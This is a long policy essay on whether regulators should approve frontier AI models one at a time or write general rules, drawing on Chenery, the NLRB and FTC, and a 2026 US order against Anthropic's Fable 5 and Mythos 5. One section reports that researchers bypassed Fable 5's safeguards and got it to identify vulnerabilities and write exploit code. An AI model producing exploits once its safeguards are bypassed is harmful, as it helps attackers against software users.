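# Case-by-case approval of frontier AI models when their risks are poorly understood

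## Deciding model by model or writing general rules

Under case-by-case approval, a regulator permits or refuses each frontier AI model individually, without a detailed general rule that determines the decision. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. The usual alternative is to write general requirements first and hold every developer to them. Supporters of case-by-case approval argue that regulators do not yet know enough about the risks to write rules that would last. Critics answer that the first firms to apply may shape the process to suit themselves, that similar models may be treated differently, and that early decisions may bind later competitors to terms their rivals helped write.

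In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. In August the government reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models and declined to publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the result as voluntary in name only. By contrast, the AI Act that the European Union passed in 2024 sets general obligations for the developers of the most capable models.

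### The vocabulary

A rule is a requirement whose content the authorities fix before anyone acts. An AI example would be a named test of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, with a mark that the model must stay below before release. A standard is a general requirement, such as "reasonably safe", whose content someone has to work out when applying it. On the road, a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, use the same comparison, but call standards "principles"; their AI example is that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". (Technical standards, the specifications that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish, are a different thing and usually sit closer to rules.)

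Rulemaking is the procedure an agency uses to issue general requirements for the future, usually after public comment in the United States. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an agency would probably have to use it to set certification criteria for all AI models. The paper also notes that US law exempts some rules from the comment requirement, including rules on military and foreign affairs and rules issued in an emergency, and that AI approval could plausibly involve all of these.

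Adjudication is the procedure by which an agency decides an individual matter. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 statute that governs how US federal agencies act, treats licensing as adjudication and defines a licence to include any permit, certificate, approval or other form of permission. The June 2026 order is an example of an individual decision about AI, though it withdrew access to models already on the market and did not answer an application. It came as a letter about two named models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

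An approval lets one product go ahead. Approval regulation requires testing before release and lets the regulator veto release based on the results. Just Security reported that Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, floated vetting new AI models before release "just like an FDA drug", referring to the Food and Drug Administration.

A decision about one model can become a precedent, which a regulator follows in later cases or must explain departing from. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had acted on a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that works only in particular circumstances. Anthropic warned that applying that standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers.

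### How specific a requirement is, and how officials make it

People who argue for flexible oversight often treat two separate choices as one. Officials have to decide how specific a requirement should be and whether to set it for everyone in advance or for one applicant at a time. All four combinations are possible, as these invented requirements illustrate.

| | For all developers, by rulemaking | For one model, by individual decision |
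|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | Every model must pass a named cyberattack test before release | This model may go on sale once its developer has closed one identified jailbreak |
| **Open-ended** | Every developer must keep risk to an acceptable level | The agency approves this model because it finds it reasonably safe |

The Administrative Procedure Act adds to the confusion by defining a "rule" as an agency statement of law or policy with "general or particular applicability" and future effect. A vague duty created through rulemaking is therefore a rule under the Act but a standard in the sense above.

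In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, a scholar of law and economics at Harvard, separates the question of how detailed a law is from the question of whether officials decide its content before or after people act. He repeats the point in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012).

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is a good example of detail without public procedure. Under the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies are to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to fix the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. A measured score with a cut-off is about as specific as a requirement gets, yet the public cannot read it, and the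 order makes no provision for comment. (The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. The threshold only marks out which models the voluntary framework covers.)

An agency that cannot yet name the right test has a good reason to avoid specific requirements, but it needs further reasons to decide each model individually. It could instead set a general duty through rulemaking, where rivals, customers and critics can all comment, and fill in the detail later. US agencies, at least, have wide freedom to choose between the two procedures, as the Supreme Court confirmed in SEC v. Chenery (1947).

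### The argument from ignorance

Schuett and colleagues make the fullest case for starting with high-level principles. They place requirements on a spectrum from such principles to specific rules, and argue that each requirement can sit at a different point. How specific a requirement should be depends largely on whether regulators understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. They suggest gauging regulators' understanding of the risk by asking whether anyone can trace the chain of events that leads to harm, how fast the risks are changing, and how far experts agree. A specific rule written without such knowledge may miss the danger or burden firms needlessly.

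Their recommendation for frontier AI rests on seven assumptions. Two are that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are still immature. For instance, tests for dangerous capabilities are central to companies' own safety policies, but in 2024 there was no best practice for running them. Another two are that frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices, since they employ many of the leading researchers and have full access to the models, and that regulators have limited expertise and information.

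The fifth assumption is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, because competition pushes them to spend too little on safety. Without it, the first four might suggest leaving safety decisions to the companies. The sixth is that regulators are better at assessing what a company has done than at writing detailed instructions for it. The seventh is that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, because they are a handful of companies worth billions, with millions of customers.

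Schuett and colleagues conclude that policymakers should begin by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, have regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. This oversight would be intrusive. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before deploying a new system, and some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. A few requirements could be specific from the start, such as what information developers must report. As best practices emerge and regulators learn, the approach should become more rule-based.

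A more rules-heavy approach might be better if one or more of the assumptions fails. Such rules could list permitted training procedures or forbidden capabilities, or cap the computing power that goes into a model. Schuett and colleagues write that the case for rules is stronger if adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can write them down, if people outside the frontier companies can innovate on safety comparably well, or if legal certainty is a key aim. In 2024 they thought that these conditions did not hold, but they expected that this might change.

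The argument depends heavily on the sixth assumption. Checking is plausibly easier than prescribing, much as an examiner can mark an essay she could not have written. But the paper offers little evidence for this beyond the observation that regulators have, or soon will have, some of the expertise and can ask outside experts for the rest. An examiner also needs some idea of what a good answer looks like. If nobody knows which test results would show that a model is safe, a regulator reading a safety case faces much the same problem as one drafting a rule.

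Regulators also cannot cite ignorance indefinitely as a reason to keep rules open-ended. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a study of how regulators learn under the EU's AI Act, accepts that some legal uncertainty leaves room for learning, but only temporarily, and rejects it as a justification for deliberately vague requirements. On that view, a regulator that starts with open-ended principles must also provide a way to replace them with more specific rules.

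Schuett and colleagues support supervised principles, but that does not by itself justify licensing. They explicitly take no stand on how to enforce the requirements, and they list licences as one option alongside mandatory insurance, fines, liability for harm and the power to take a system off the market. A regime that gave inspectors full access but no veto over releases would be compatible with all seven assumptions.

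Poorly understood risks justify approval regulation only if at least three other conditions hold. Harm after release must be so large or so hard to reverse that fines and recalls come too late. The evidence available before release must be good enough to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. And the harm from delays and wrong refusals must be smaller than the harm that the veto prevents. Poor understanding of the risks establishes none of these conditions and makes the second harder to meet. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who have examined regulation modeled on drug approval, doubt that it currently suits frontier AI.

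### When a rule pays for itself

If a regulator will be deciding on models anyway, though, Kaplow's 1992 article can help it judge whether to write a rule first. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because officials must work out the right answer in advance for cases that may never arise, but it takes less work to apply, because under a standard someone has to work out the answer each time. So the more often a question comes up, the stronger the case for a rule.

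A simplified version fits in one line. Let a rule cost *R* to write and *a* each time the agency applies it, and let an individual decision without a rule cost *c*. After *n* models the rule has cost *R* + *an* and individual decisions would have cost *cn*. The rule is the cheaper choice once

*n* > *R* / (*c* − *a*).

If applying the rule costs as much as deciding afresh, it never pays.

In an invented example, writing a rule costs $20 million, deciding on one model without a rule costs $3 million, and checking one model against the rule costs $1 million. The rule saves $2 million per model, so it breaks even after ten models. At ten models a year, it saves money overall only if it stays useful for more than a year.

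| Useful life of the rule | Models decided | Total cost with the rule | Total cost deciding individually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5 | $25 million | $15 million |
| One year | 10 | $30 million | $30 million |
| Three years | 30 | $50 million | $90 million |

*(All figures invented for illustration.)*

A regulator might have to decide on about ten frontier models a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts frontier training runs at one or two a year for each of a few companies, so five companies with two runs each would make ten. But a company can release several versions from one training run, so the number of decisions could be much higher if every update needs its own.

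A rule's useful life is harder to guess, and a change of government can shorten it just as a change in technology can. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created an export-control category covering model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. As an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog recounts, the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May of that year, although no new discovery about AI had made it obsolete.

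Making rules cheaper to revise would also change the comparison. In the example, a rule that lasts six months saves $10 million over its five decisions, so it is still worth writing if each new edition costs less than that. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that the thresholds determining which developers a law covers be flexible and easy to update, so that they don't become locked in. A regulator worried about rules going out of date could therefore make them quicker to amend instead of avoiding them. However, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* predicts that US rulemaking will be too slow to keep up with improvements in the efficiency of AI algorithms.

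The formula leaves out at least three things, any of which could outweigh what it counts. The most obvious is error, since rules often catch cases they should not and miss cases they should catch. If a crude rule did $1 million more harm per model than individual decisions would, the saving per model would halve and the break-even point would move from ten decisions to twenty. At $2 million, the rule would never recover its cost. Individual decisions could just as easily do more harm than a rule, since officials with thirty days and one company's evidence may decide badly. Where the possible harm is a catastrophe, a few million dollars of administrative cost hardly matters, and the better method is the one that makes fewer serious mistakes.

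The formula also leaves out what the agency learns from each decision. If ten individual decisions cut the cost of writing a sound rule from $20 million to $10 million, a rule written then would pay for itself after five more models. This is the progression Schuett and colleagues have in mind. But experience can also make individual decisions cheaper. If their cost falls from $3 million to $2 million while *R* stays the same, the break-even point rises to twenty models. The agency then has less reason to ever write the rule, so case-by-case approval may not lead to general rules.

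Case-by-case approval also leaves developers uncertain. Kaplow's analysis includes what private parties spend to find out what the law requires, while the one-line version counts only the agency's costs. He mainly considered standards that get their content after people have acted, whereas a developer that needs approval learns the answer before release but after paying for training. Schuett and colleagues assume that rich companies can cope with this uncertainty, but their customers may find it harder. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and could not begin restoring access until 1 July, the day after it was notified that the controls had been lifted, according to the announcement reproduced by Willison (2026). This was a recall rather than a refused application, but the problem in both cases is dependence on an unpredictable decision.

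### Three worries that evidence can test

It is easy to state the objections to case-by-case approval so loosely that they fit almost any history. Each needs to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false.

Capture means regulation that comes to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. A close relationship between regulator and firms does not prove capture, because a regulator with little expertise has to learn from the companies. Schuett and colleagues concede this when they ask for a collaborative relationship and warn of industry capture in the same passage. One can test for capture by checking whether the first applicant supplied the tests or conditions, whether the regulator adopted them without an independent check, and whether they then protected the applicant while harming rivals or safety. Evidence against capture would include refusals, conditions the applicant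 fought, and tests from outside the industry.

A regulator is inconsistent if it gives different answers on two products that are alike in every respect it claims to care about, and states no reason. Different treatment alone doesn't show inconsistency, since a firm with a poor safety record may deserve a harder look. Nobody can tell whether a regulator is being consistent unless it publishes its criteria or reasons. The AI news site Transformer made this complaint in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which called the June order arbitrary. Transformer saw no formal testing process or agreed threshold behind the order, and given the government's bad relations with Anthropic, it could not tell whether the order was a safety judgement or an attempt to hurt the company.

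Binding precedent could hold later applicants to terms set for the first one, even though they had no part in setting them and even after knowledge has advanced. One can check whether later applicants had to meet the early terms, how long the regulator took to change them, and what a firm had to do to get an exception. It also matters who gained, because the first applicant may get a standard that suits its own product, or it may pay to work out an approval path that its competitors then follow at lower cost.

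A regulator that follows its earlier decisions closely will treat like cases alike, but it will also repeat its early mistakes. If it departs from those decisions more freely, it can correct the mistakes, but its decisions become harder to predict. In practice, the important things are whether it gives reasons for departing and whether it eventually replaces the individual decisions with a general rule.

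Four older fields have long enough records to check these claims against: nuclear reactors, gene therapy trials, drugs and medical devices, and commercial drones. This report uses them because regulators in each approved individual products or projects before they had general rules, so we can see what happened to later applicants and whether rules followed. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers have mostly picked case studies for AI by intuition. The paper instead scores US agencies on five measures, including staff expertise, enforcement against large companies and attention to uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates drones, all score in the top 5 percent. This supports studying these agencies, but it doesn't support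 choosing any particular episode in their history.

Four fields chosen in this way can show whether the feared mechanisms occur, and what stopped them where they did not, but not how often case-by-case approval succeeds. Some of the analogies are also closer than others. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology first, and that this is not true of AI. The European Union's AI Act partly makes up for this, since it concerns the same models and the same poorly understood risks, and legislators wrote its general obligations first.

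## SEC v. Chenery and the legal case for individual decisions

A US agency that reviewed frontier models one at a time, before it had any rules, would rely on two Supreme Court decisions in SEC v. Chenery Corp. The Court first rejected (Chenery I, 1943) and then upheld (Chenery II, 1947) a decision that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had made without a general rule. Both cases arose from a utility company's request for the SEC's approval, so they are closer to AI licensing than most cases about fines.

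### The managers' shares

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required the companies that controlled local gas, water and electricity suppliers to reorganise on terms the SEC found "fair and equitable". Federal Water Service Corporation filed its first plan in November 1937. Over the next two and a half years, while the SEC considered a series of plans, Christopher Chenery and other managers bought 12,407 of the company's roughly 159,000 preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the plan they proposed in 1940, those shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million and given the managers more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock.

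The SEC found no fraud or concealment, and no statute, regulation or court decision forbade the purchases. But the SEC would approve the plan only if the managers gave up these shares for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest, while the other preferred shareholders received new stock.

The SEC said it was applying settled court decisions on the duties of trustees. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court held, four to three, that those decisions did not establish the duty the SEC had relied on. By then, the SEC's lawyers had a better argument, based on the agency's experience of how managers can time and steer a reorganisation. The Court would not uphold the order on that basis because the SEC had not given that reason when it issued the order.

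The majority added that the case would have looked very different if the SEC had first issued a general rule. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote the opinion, deliberately kept this point vague. He told the Chief Justice in a January 1943 letter that he preferred to make it "by innuendo" so that the SEC would not take it as a hint to issue such a rule.

The SEC issued no regulation. In 1945 it turned the managers down again, this time relying on the 1935 Act and its own experience with reorganisations. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that refusal in June 1947 by five votes to two. Justice Robert Jackson pointed out in dissent that the order, the evidence and the statute were the same as before, and that only the SEC's explanation and the Court's membership had changed.

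### What the Court allowed, and on what conditions

Justice Frank Murphy's opinion describes three situations in which an agency needs the power to decide case by case. The agency may face a problem it could not reasonably have foreseen. It may have too little experience of a problem to turn a tentative judgement into a hard rule, which is the legal form of the argument from ignorance. Or the problem may vary too much between cases for a general rule to cover it. Murphy concluded that the choice between rules and individual decisions lies "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency".

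People who quote that line often leave out an earlier one, which says that agencies should fill the gaps in a statute through rules "as much as possible". Murphy reasoned that an agency, unlike a court, can make law for the future by issuing rules, so it has less need to make law by deciding cases. But he gave no way to enforce this preference, such as a deadline for replacing individual decisions with a rule or a number of cases after which an agency must write one.

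The Court also held that the SEC had to decide whether the managers' proposal met the standard in the Act, and could not approve it merely because no rule forbade it. By the same logic, an AI licensing agency would not have to approve a model just because the agency had not yet published a test. But the agency would need a statute that requires approval and sets a standard for it, as the 1935 Act did.

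An agency that decides case by case must explain its decisions clearly enough that a court does not have to guess at its reasoning. The SEC reached the same result both times, but it lost in 1943 and won in 1947 because only its second explanation was clear enough. Stated reasons are useful because later applicants can cite them and critics can challenge them, though Justice Hugo Black, who dissented in 1943, thought the Court was only making the SEC use more words. For the same reason, it matters whether the 2026 AI reviews gave reasons.

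Retroactive effect was a harder problem, because the managers had bought their shares before the SEC announced its objection. Murphy answered that the first case of any kind has some retroactive effect. He said an agency may apply a new standard to past conduct if a court finds that this does less harm than a result that defeats the statute's purpose or offends legal and equitable principles. Here the managers lost an expected profit and some control, but got their money back with interest. Against that loss, the SEC saw a danger that managers buying shares would run the reorganisation to suit themselves.

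This test gives applicants little protection. The agency supplies most of the evidence about the harm its new standard would prevent, and in 1947 the Court largely accepted the agency's account. An AI developer that spent heavily on training a model before learning what the agency wanted to see could expect similar treatment.

### Jackson's objection

Jackson mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's "accumulated experience in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted". This is a real difficulty for anyone who defends individual decisions on the ground of ignorance, because the same ignorance that excuses an agency from writing a rule also weakens its claim that courts should trust its judgement. The SEC could at least reply that it knew a great deal about reorganisations in general, if not about this practice. An AI regulator would need some comparable background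 to make the same reply.

He also complained that the SEC had not announced a standard. In its own opinion, the agency warned that a fixed rule might be unfair in other cases, such as where a manager had bought a few shares incidentally. Managers elsewhere therefore could not tell whether they would lose their shares too. By contrast, Black had thought in 1943 that a single decision would serve as general notice to the trade, and that the SEC was moving towards the same result in several other cases.

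Later events seem to support Jackson. In a later round of the litigation, which an appeals court decided in 1951, Chenery's side argued that the SEC had since rejected the principle and had never applied it in another reorganisation. Gary Lawson, a law professor, and Joseph Postell, a political scientist, accept that claim. If it is right, the leading precedent for developing standards case by case involved a standard that the SEC applied to only one company.

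### The Labor Board as a test

The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees votes by US employees on whether to unionize, offers far more evidence because it has made most of its policy by deciding cases. In Excelsior Underwear (1966), it announced that employers must give unions the names and addresses of all eligible voters. It invited selected employer groups and unions to comment, exempted the companies in the case, and applied the requirement only to elections ordered or agreed to more than 30 days later. When the Board demanded a list from another company, Wyman-Gordon, the company objected that Excelsior was a rule made without the public notice and comment that rules require.

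In NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co. (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company, although six of the nine justices agreed with its objection to the National Labor Relations Board's earlier Excelsior decision. Four of the six thought the Board's direct order to Wyman-Gordon was valid on its own, and the other three justices saw nothing wrong with Excelsior. In their opinion, the four justices distinguished precedents from rules. They reasoned that past decisions can guide later ones, but a company that was not a party to them has no duty to obey them until the agency orders it to.

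That distinction did little to help Wyman-Gordon, because the Board's acting regional director thought Excelsior bound him and had refused to consider the company's arguments against the list. So a precedent that does not legally bind an applicant may still decide its case if the official handling it refuses to reconsider the question.

Justice William Douglas, dissenting, drew on work by the legal scholar David Shapiro that points to two further problems. A questionable rule seems more likely to survive challenges from outsiders when the facts of a particular case obscure it, and agencies seem freer to disregard their own past decisions than their regulations.

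Five years later, in NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co. (1974), the Supreme Court gave the Board even more discretion. The case concerned buyers, the staff who purchase a company's supplies. Earlier Board decisions had treated buyers as managers, who had no right to unionise, and an appeals court ruled that the Board could change this only by rulemaking. All nine justices rejected that requirement, although they split five to four on whether the law protected managers at all. The Court doubted that any general standard would be much use, because the country had perhaps hundreds of thousands of buyers, whose duties varied by company and industry.

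This qualifies the break-even formula, because frequency favours a rule only if the cases are similar enough for one answer to fit them. There are far fewer frontier models than buyers, but a handful of firms build them by broadly similar methods, so they might suit a rule better.

In Bell Aerospace, the Court also said that relying on individual decisions could sometimes be an abuse of discretion. It stressed that the Board was not imposing fines, damages or new liability on people who had relied in good faith on its earlier statements. It conceded that rulemaking would have let the Board hear from the rest of industry and labour, but thought that hearing the company and its buyers could be enough. That reasoning is less convincing where a decision will shape the terms for competitors who are not part of the proceeding.

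### When an agency changes its mind

The Board has often reversed itself. Justice Byron White recounted in his partial dissent in Bell Aerospace that the Board at first let supervisors form their own unions, refused to in 1943, and allowed it again by 1945. Congress removed supervisors from the law's protection in 1947.

Policy followed membership more clearly in the Board's decisions on graduate students who teach or do research for their universities, which changed twice while the relevant words of the statute stayed the same. In 2000 the Board decided that such students at New York University were employees with a right to unionise. In 2004, with a majority of Republican appointees, it decided the opposite in a case about Brown University. In 2016, with a majority of Democratic appointees, it overruled the Brown decision in a case about Columbia University.

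US law permits such reversals as long as the agency explains them. Under FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009), an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain more fully if it contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. The Board wrote long opinions each time it changed its mind about graduate students, so a duty to explain did little to keep its policy stable.

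Notice is a separate question. The Fox case began when the Federal Communications Commission, which had previously tolerated isolated swear words on television, decided that a single one could be indecent. The Court allowed the change in 2009, but in 2012 it set aside the agency's findings against the broadcasters because they had aired the programmes before the change, without fair warning.

Applicants for product approval have been less successful. In FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments (2025), companies seeking to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids argued that the Food and Drug Administration had said one kind of evidence would be sufficient, then refused their applications for lacking another. The Supreme Court unanimously found the refusals consistent enough with the agency's earlier guidance about scientific evidence. A developer applying under loosely worded guidance therefore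 takes a considerable risk.

Rulemaking would not necessarily have made the Board more consistent. In 2020, under Trump appointees, it issued a rule on when two companies jointly employ the same workers. In 2023, under Biden appointees, it issued a replacement, which a federal court struck down the next year. Much of the inconsistency comes from how presidents appoint the members, whichever procedure the Board uses. However, the Board limits its own reversals by applying a precedent unless three members vote to overrule it, according to the law firm Proskauer.

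Courts may now be narrowing the Board's freedom. In Cemex (2023), the Board made it easier to order an employer to bargain with a union that had lost an election, if the employer had broken the law beforehand. The Board applied Cemex to the owner of a Kentucky bourbon distillery, but in March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit refused to enforce the order in *Brown-Forman Corp. v. NLRB*. Bloomberg Government's *Court Skepticism Over NLRB Labor Policy Power Set to Spread* (2026) explains that two of the three judges found that the Board had neither derived the Cemex framework from the facts of Cemex nor created it to resolve that dispute. They relied on Loper Bright, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires courts to judge for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its powers. The third judge thought Bell Aerospace settled the matter in the Board's favour.

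According to Bloomberg, no appeals court had rejected a Board precedent on this ground for nearly 60 years. The ruling is binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, according to the law firm Littler, but the Board may keep applying Cemex elsewhere. The same conduct could therefore have different consequences in Ohio and Indiana. In June 2026 the distillery's owner was urging the full appeals court not to reconsider the ruling (Campbell, 2026, *Biz Defends 6th Circ. Ruling Limiting NLRB Policy Powers*). If other courts apply the same reasoning to licensing, an agency could still refuse one AI model for reasons specific to that model, but could not use the refusal to announce a threshold for every developer.

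### Whether lawyers read Chenery II too broadly

Lawson and Postell (2023), in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, argue that the case never gave agencies a free choice between rules and individual decisions. Only four justices signed Murphy's opinion. A fifth agreed only with the result, and two took no part. Murphy wrote that the choice belongs "primarily", not exclusively, to the agency, and he preferred rules. He also treated the SEC's order as an application of the words "fair and equitable" in the Act. On their reading, an agency without a rule may apply the statute, subject to a court's interpretation, but may not invent new duties.

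This rests on a constitutional argument. Agencies can make law only with power that Congress gives them, and Congress can give only power that it has. According to Lawson and Postell, Congress may deprive people of life, liberty or property only through general laws that apply to future conduct. They conclude that it cannot authorise an agency to do so by creating a new standard and applying it to one person's past conduct. They admit that this departs from current doctrine and that a litigant who argued it directly would fail. They offer it as a reason to read statutes narrowly, with a presumption against making law in individual cases.

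Their closest example to AI licensing is the Drug Enforcement Administration, which can revoke a pharmacy's registration for filling prescriptions despite "red flags" of drug abuse. The agency has never published a list of the red flags, so pharmacists have to infer them from past enforcement, and some have become reluctant to dispense drugs that treat opioid addiction. The constitutional argument covers only decisions that take away life, liberty or property, so it would more plausibly apply to an order to withdraw an AI model already on sale than to a refusal to approve a new one.

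The usual reading describes current law better. The 1935 Act expressly let the SEC proceed by rule or by order. The small number of justices who joined the 1947 opinion mattered much less after all nine justices endorsed the Board's freedom to choose between the two in Bell Aerospace. Chenery I also had only four votes, as Frankfurter privately warned Jackson while Jackson was drafting his dissent. Lawson and Postell themselves acknowledge that later courts have been generous to agencies.

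Even a court that adopted their view could still allow case-by-case approval of AI models if Congress had passed a licensing statute with a meaningful standard. Current doctrine makes it hard for an agency to claim this power under older statutes. Their best argument is that a company should not be penalized for breaking a standard it could not have known about, and the Supreme Court already moved partway toward that rule in Bell Aerospace and the 2012 Fox decision.

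### Settlements that work like precedents

All these disputes reached a court because someone refused to give in, but companies usually settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The agency brings a complaint against one company at a time rather than defining those acts in advance by rule. Lawson and Postell note that for its first half-century it could only order a company to stop, so the first company to learn of a new standard was not penalized for having breached it. In the 1970s Congress let the FTC seek civil penalties from companies that violated its orders, and later compensation for consumers.

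Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog examined how this works for personal data in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). The FTC had been bringing privacy cases since the late 1990s, and nearly all had ended in settlements rather than court decisions. Yet companies studied the published complaints and settlements to learn what the FTC expected. Solove and Hartzog argue that the settlements had come to work like a body of judge-made law, with some standards so specific that they resembled rules. They largely approve of this development and see it as the basis for stronger privacy protection.

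A settlement legally binds only the company that signs it, but a lawyer advising another company will treat its terms as the safest guide available. The signing company had little reason to resist a term that would cost its rivals more. Licence conditions could spread in the same way, since a developer that has just won approval has little to gain by challenging them.

LabMD, a small medical laboratory, was one of the few companies to fight the FTC. The agency had ordered it to set up a "reasonable" data security programme, in terms much like those of earlier settlements. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the order because it named no specific practice to stop and left the company to guess what would count as reasonable. By then the FTC had been using similar terms for more than a decade. It made its later orders more specific.

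## US government reviews of frontier models in 2026

The SEC could refuse Chenery's plan because a statute required the company to seek the SEC's approval, but no US statute requires AI developers to seek such approval. In the summer of 2026 the government still forced Anthropic to take two models off the market, got OpenAI to limit the launch of its next series, and wrote a framework for reviewing later models. It published neither the framework nor a reasoned decision on any of these models. Most of what outsiders know comes from the two companies and from unnamed people who dealt with officials.

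### The June order

The Center for American Progress traces Executive Order 14409 to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with breakthrough hacking abilities. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. The order's aims include stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and keeping the US lead in AI, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

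Under section 3 of the order, developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. According to the Federal Register text, the 30 days end when those partners get access, so the public may have to wait longer. The order also tells agencies to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access would let defenders repair flaws before attackers could use the same model to find them.

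The order's disclaimer of licensing applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers intact. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue to enforce the disclaimer. Just Security noted that the order invoked no statutory authority for mandatory permits, and predicted that courts would stop any attempt to require them without such authority. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, which Congress has largely shielded from the courts.

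### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. So at least some officials were familiar with the product before the government acted against it.

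Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June ordering it to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is seeking the government's records. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

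The letter gave no details of the security concern, and at that point Anthropic had heard the government's evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

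Anthropic then tested other models on the same cases. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still use other models to do everything the order was meant to prevent.

However, the only public account of these tests comes from the company that had the most to gain from the result. The government might also have been more worried about what a better version of the bypass could unlock than about what the researchers had demonstrated. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. That concern would have been a good reason to act quickly, but officials did not mention it in the letter.

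On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

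Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would assign staff to work alongside government testers, quickly report serious safeguard bypasses, share its threat intelligence before publishing it, and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. Some of this extended existing practice, since the company had been giving the government access for testing for nearly two years.

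The Commerce Department's testing unit, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes it hard to know why the government changed its mind. The new classifier or the promises may have satisfied officials, or officials may have concluded that the original report was less serious than they had thought. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". As quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, his post does not mention any test that the model had to pass.

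In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute created that power and that the process was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It complained that this order met none of those conditions.

### Whether Anthropic could have appealed

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Anthropic got the controls lifted through private talks. The company had few other options. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security its main export-control powers, exempts the bureau's work under that law from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, adjudication and judicial review. The bureau therefore doesn't have to invite comments before it imposes a control, and a company cannot use the Administrative Procedure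 Act to have a court strike the control down as arbitrary. The requirement in Chenery I that agencies give clear reasons has little force if courts cannot enforce it.

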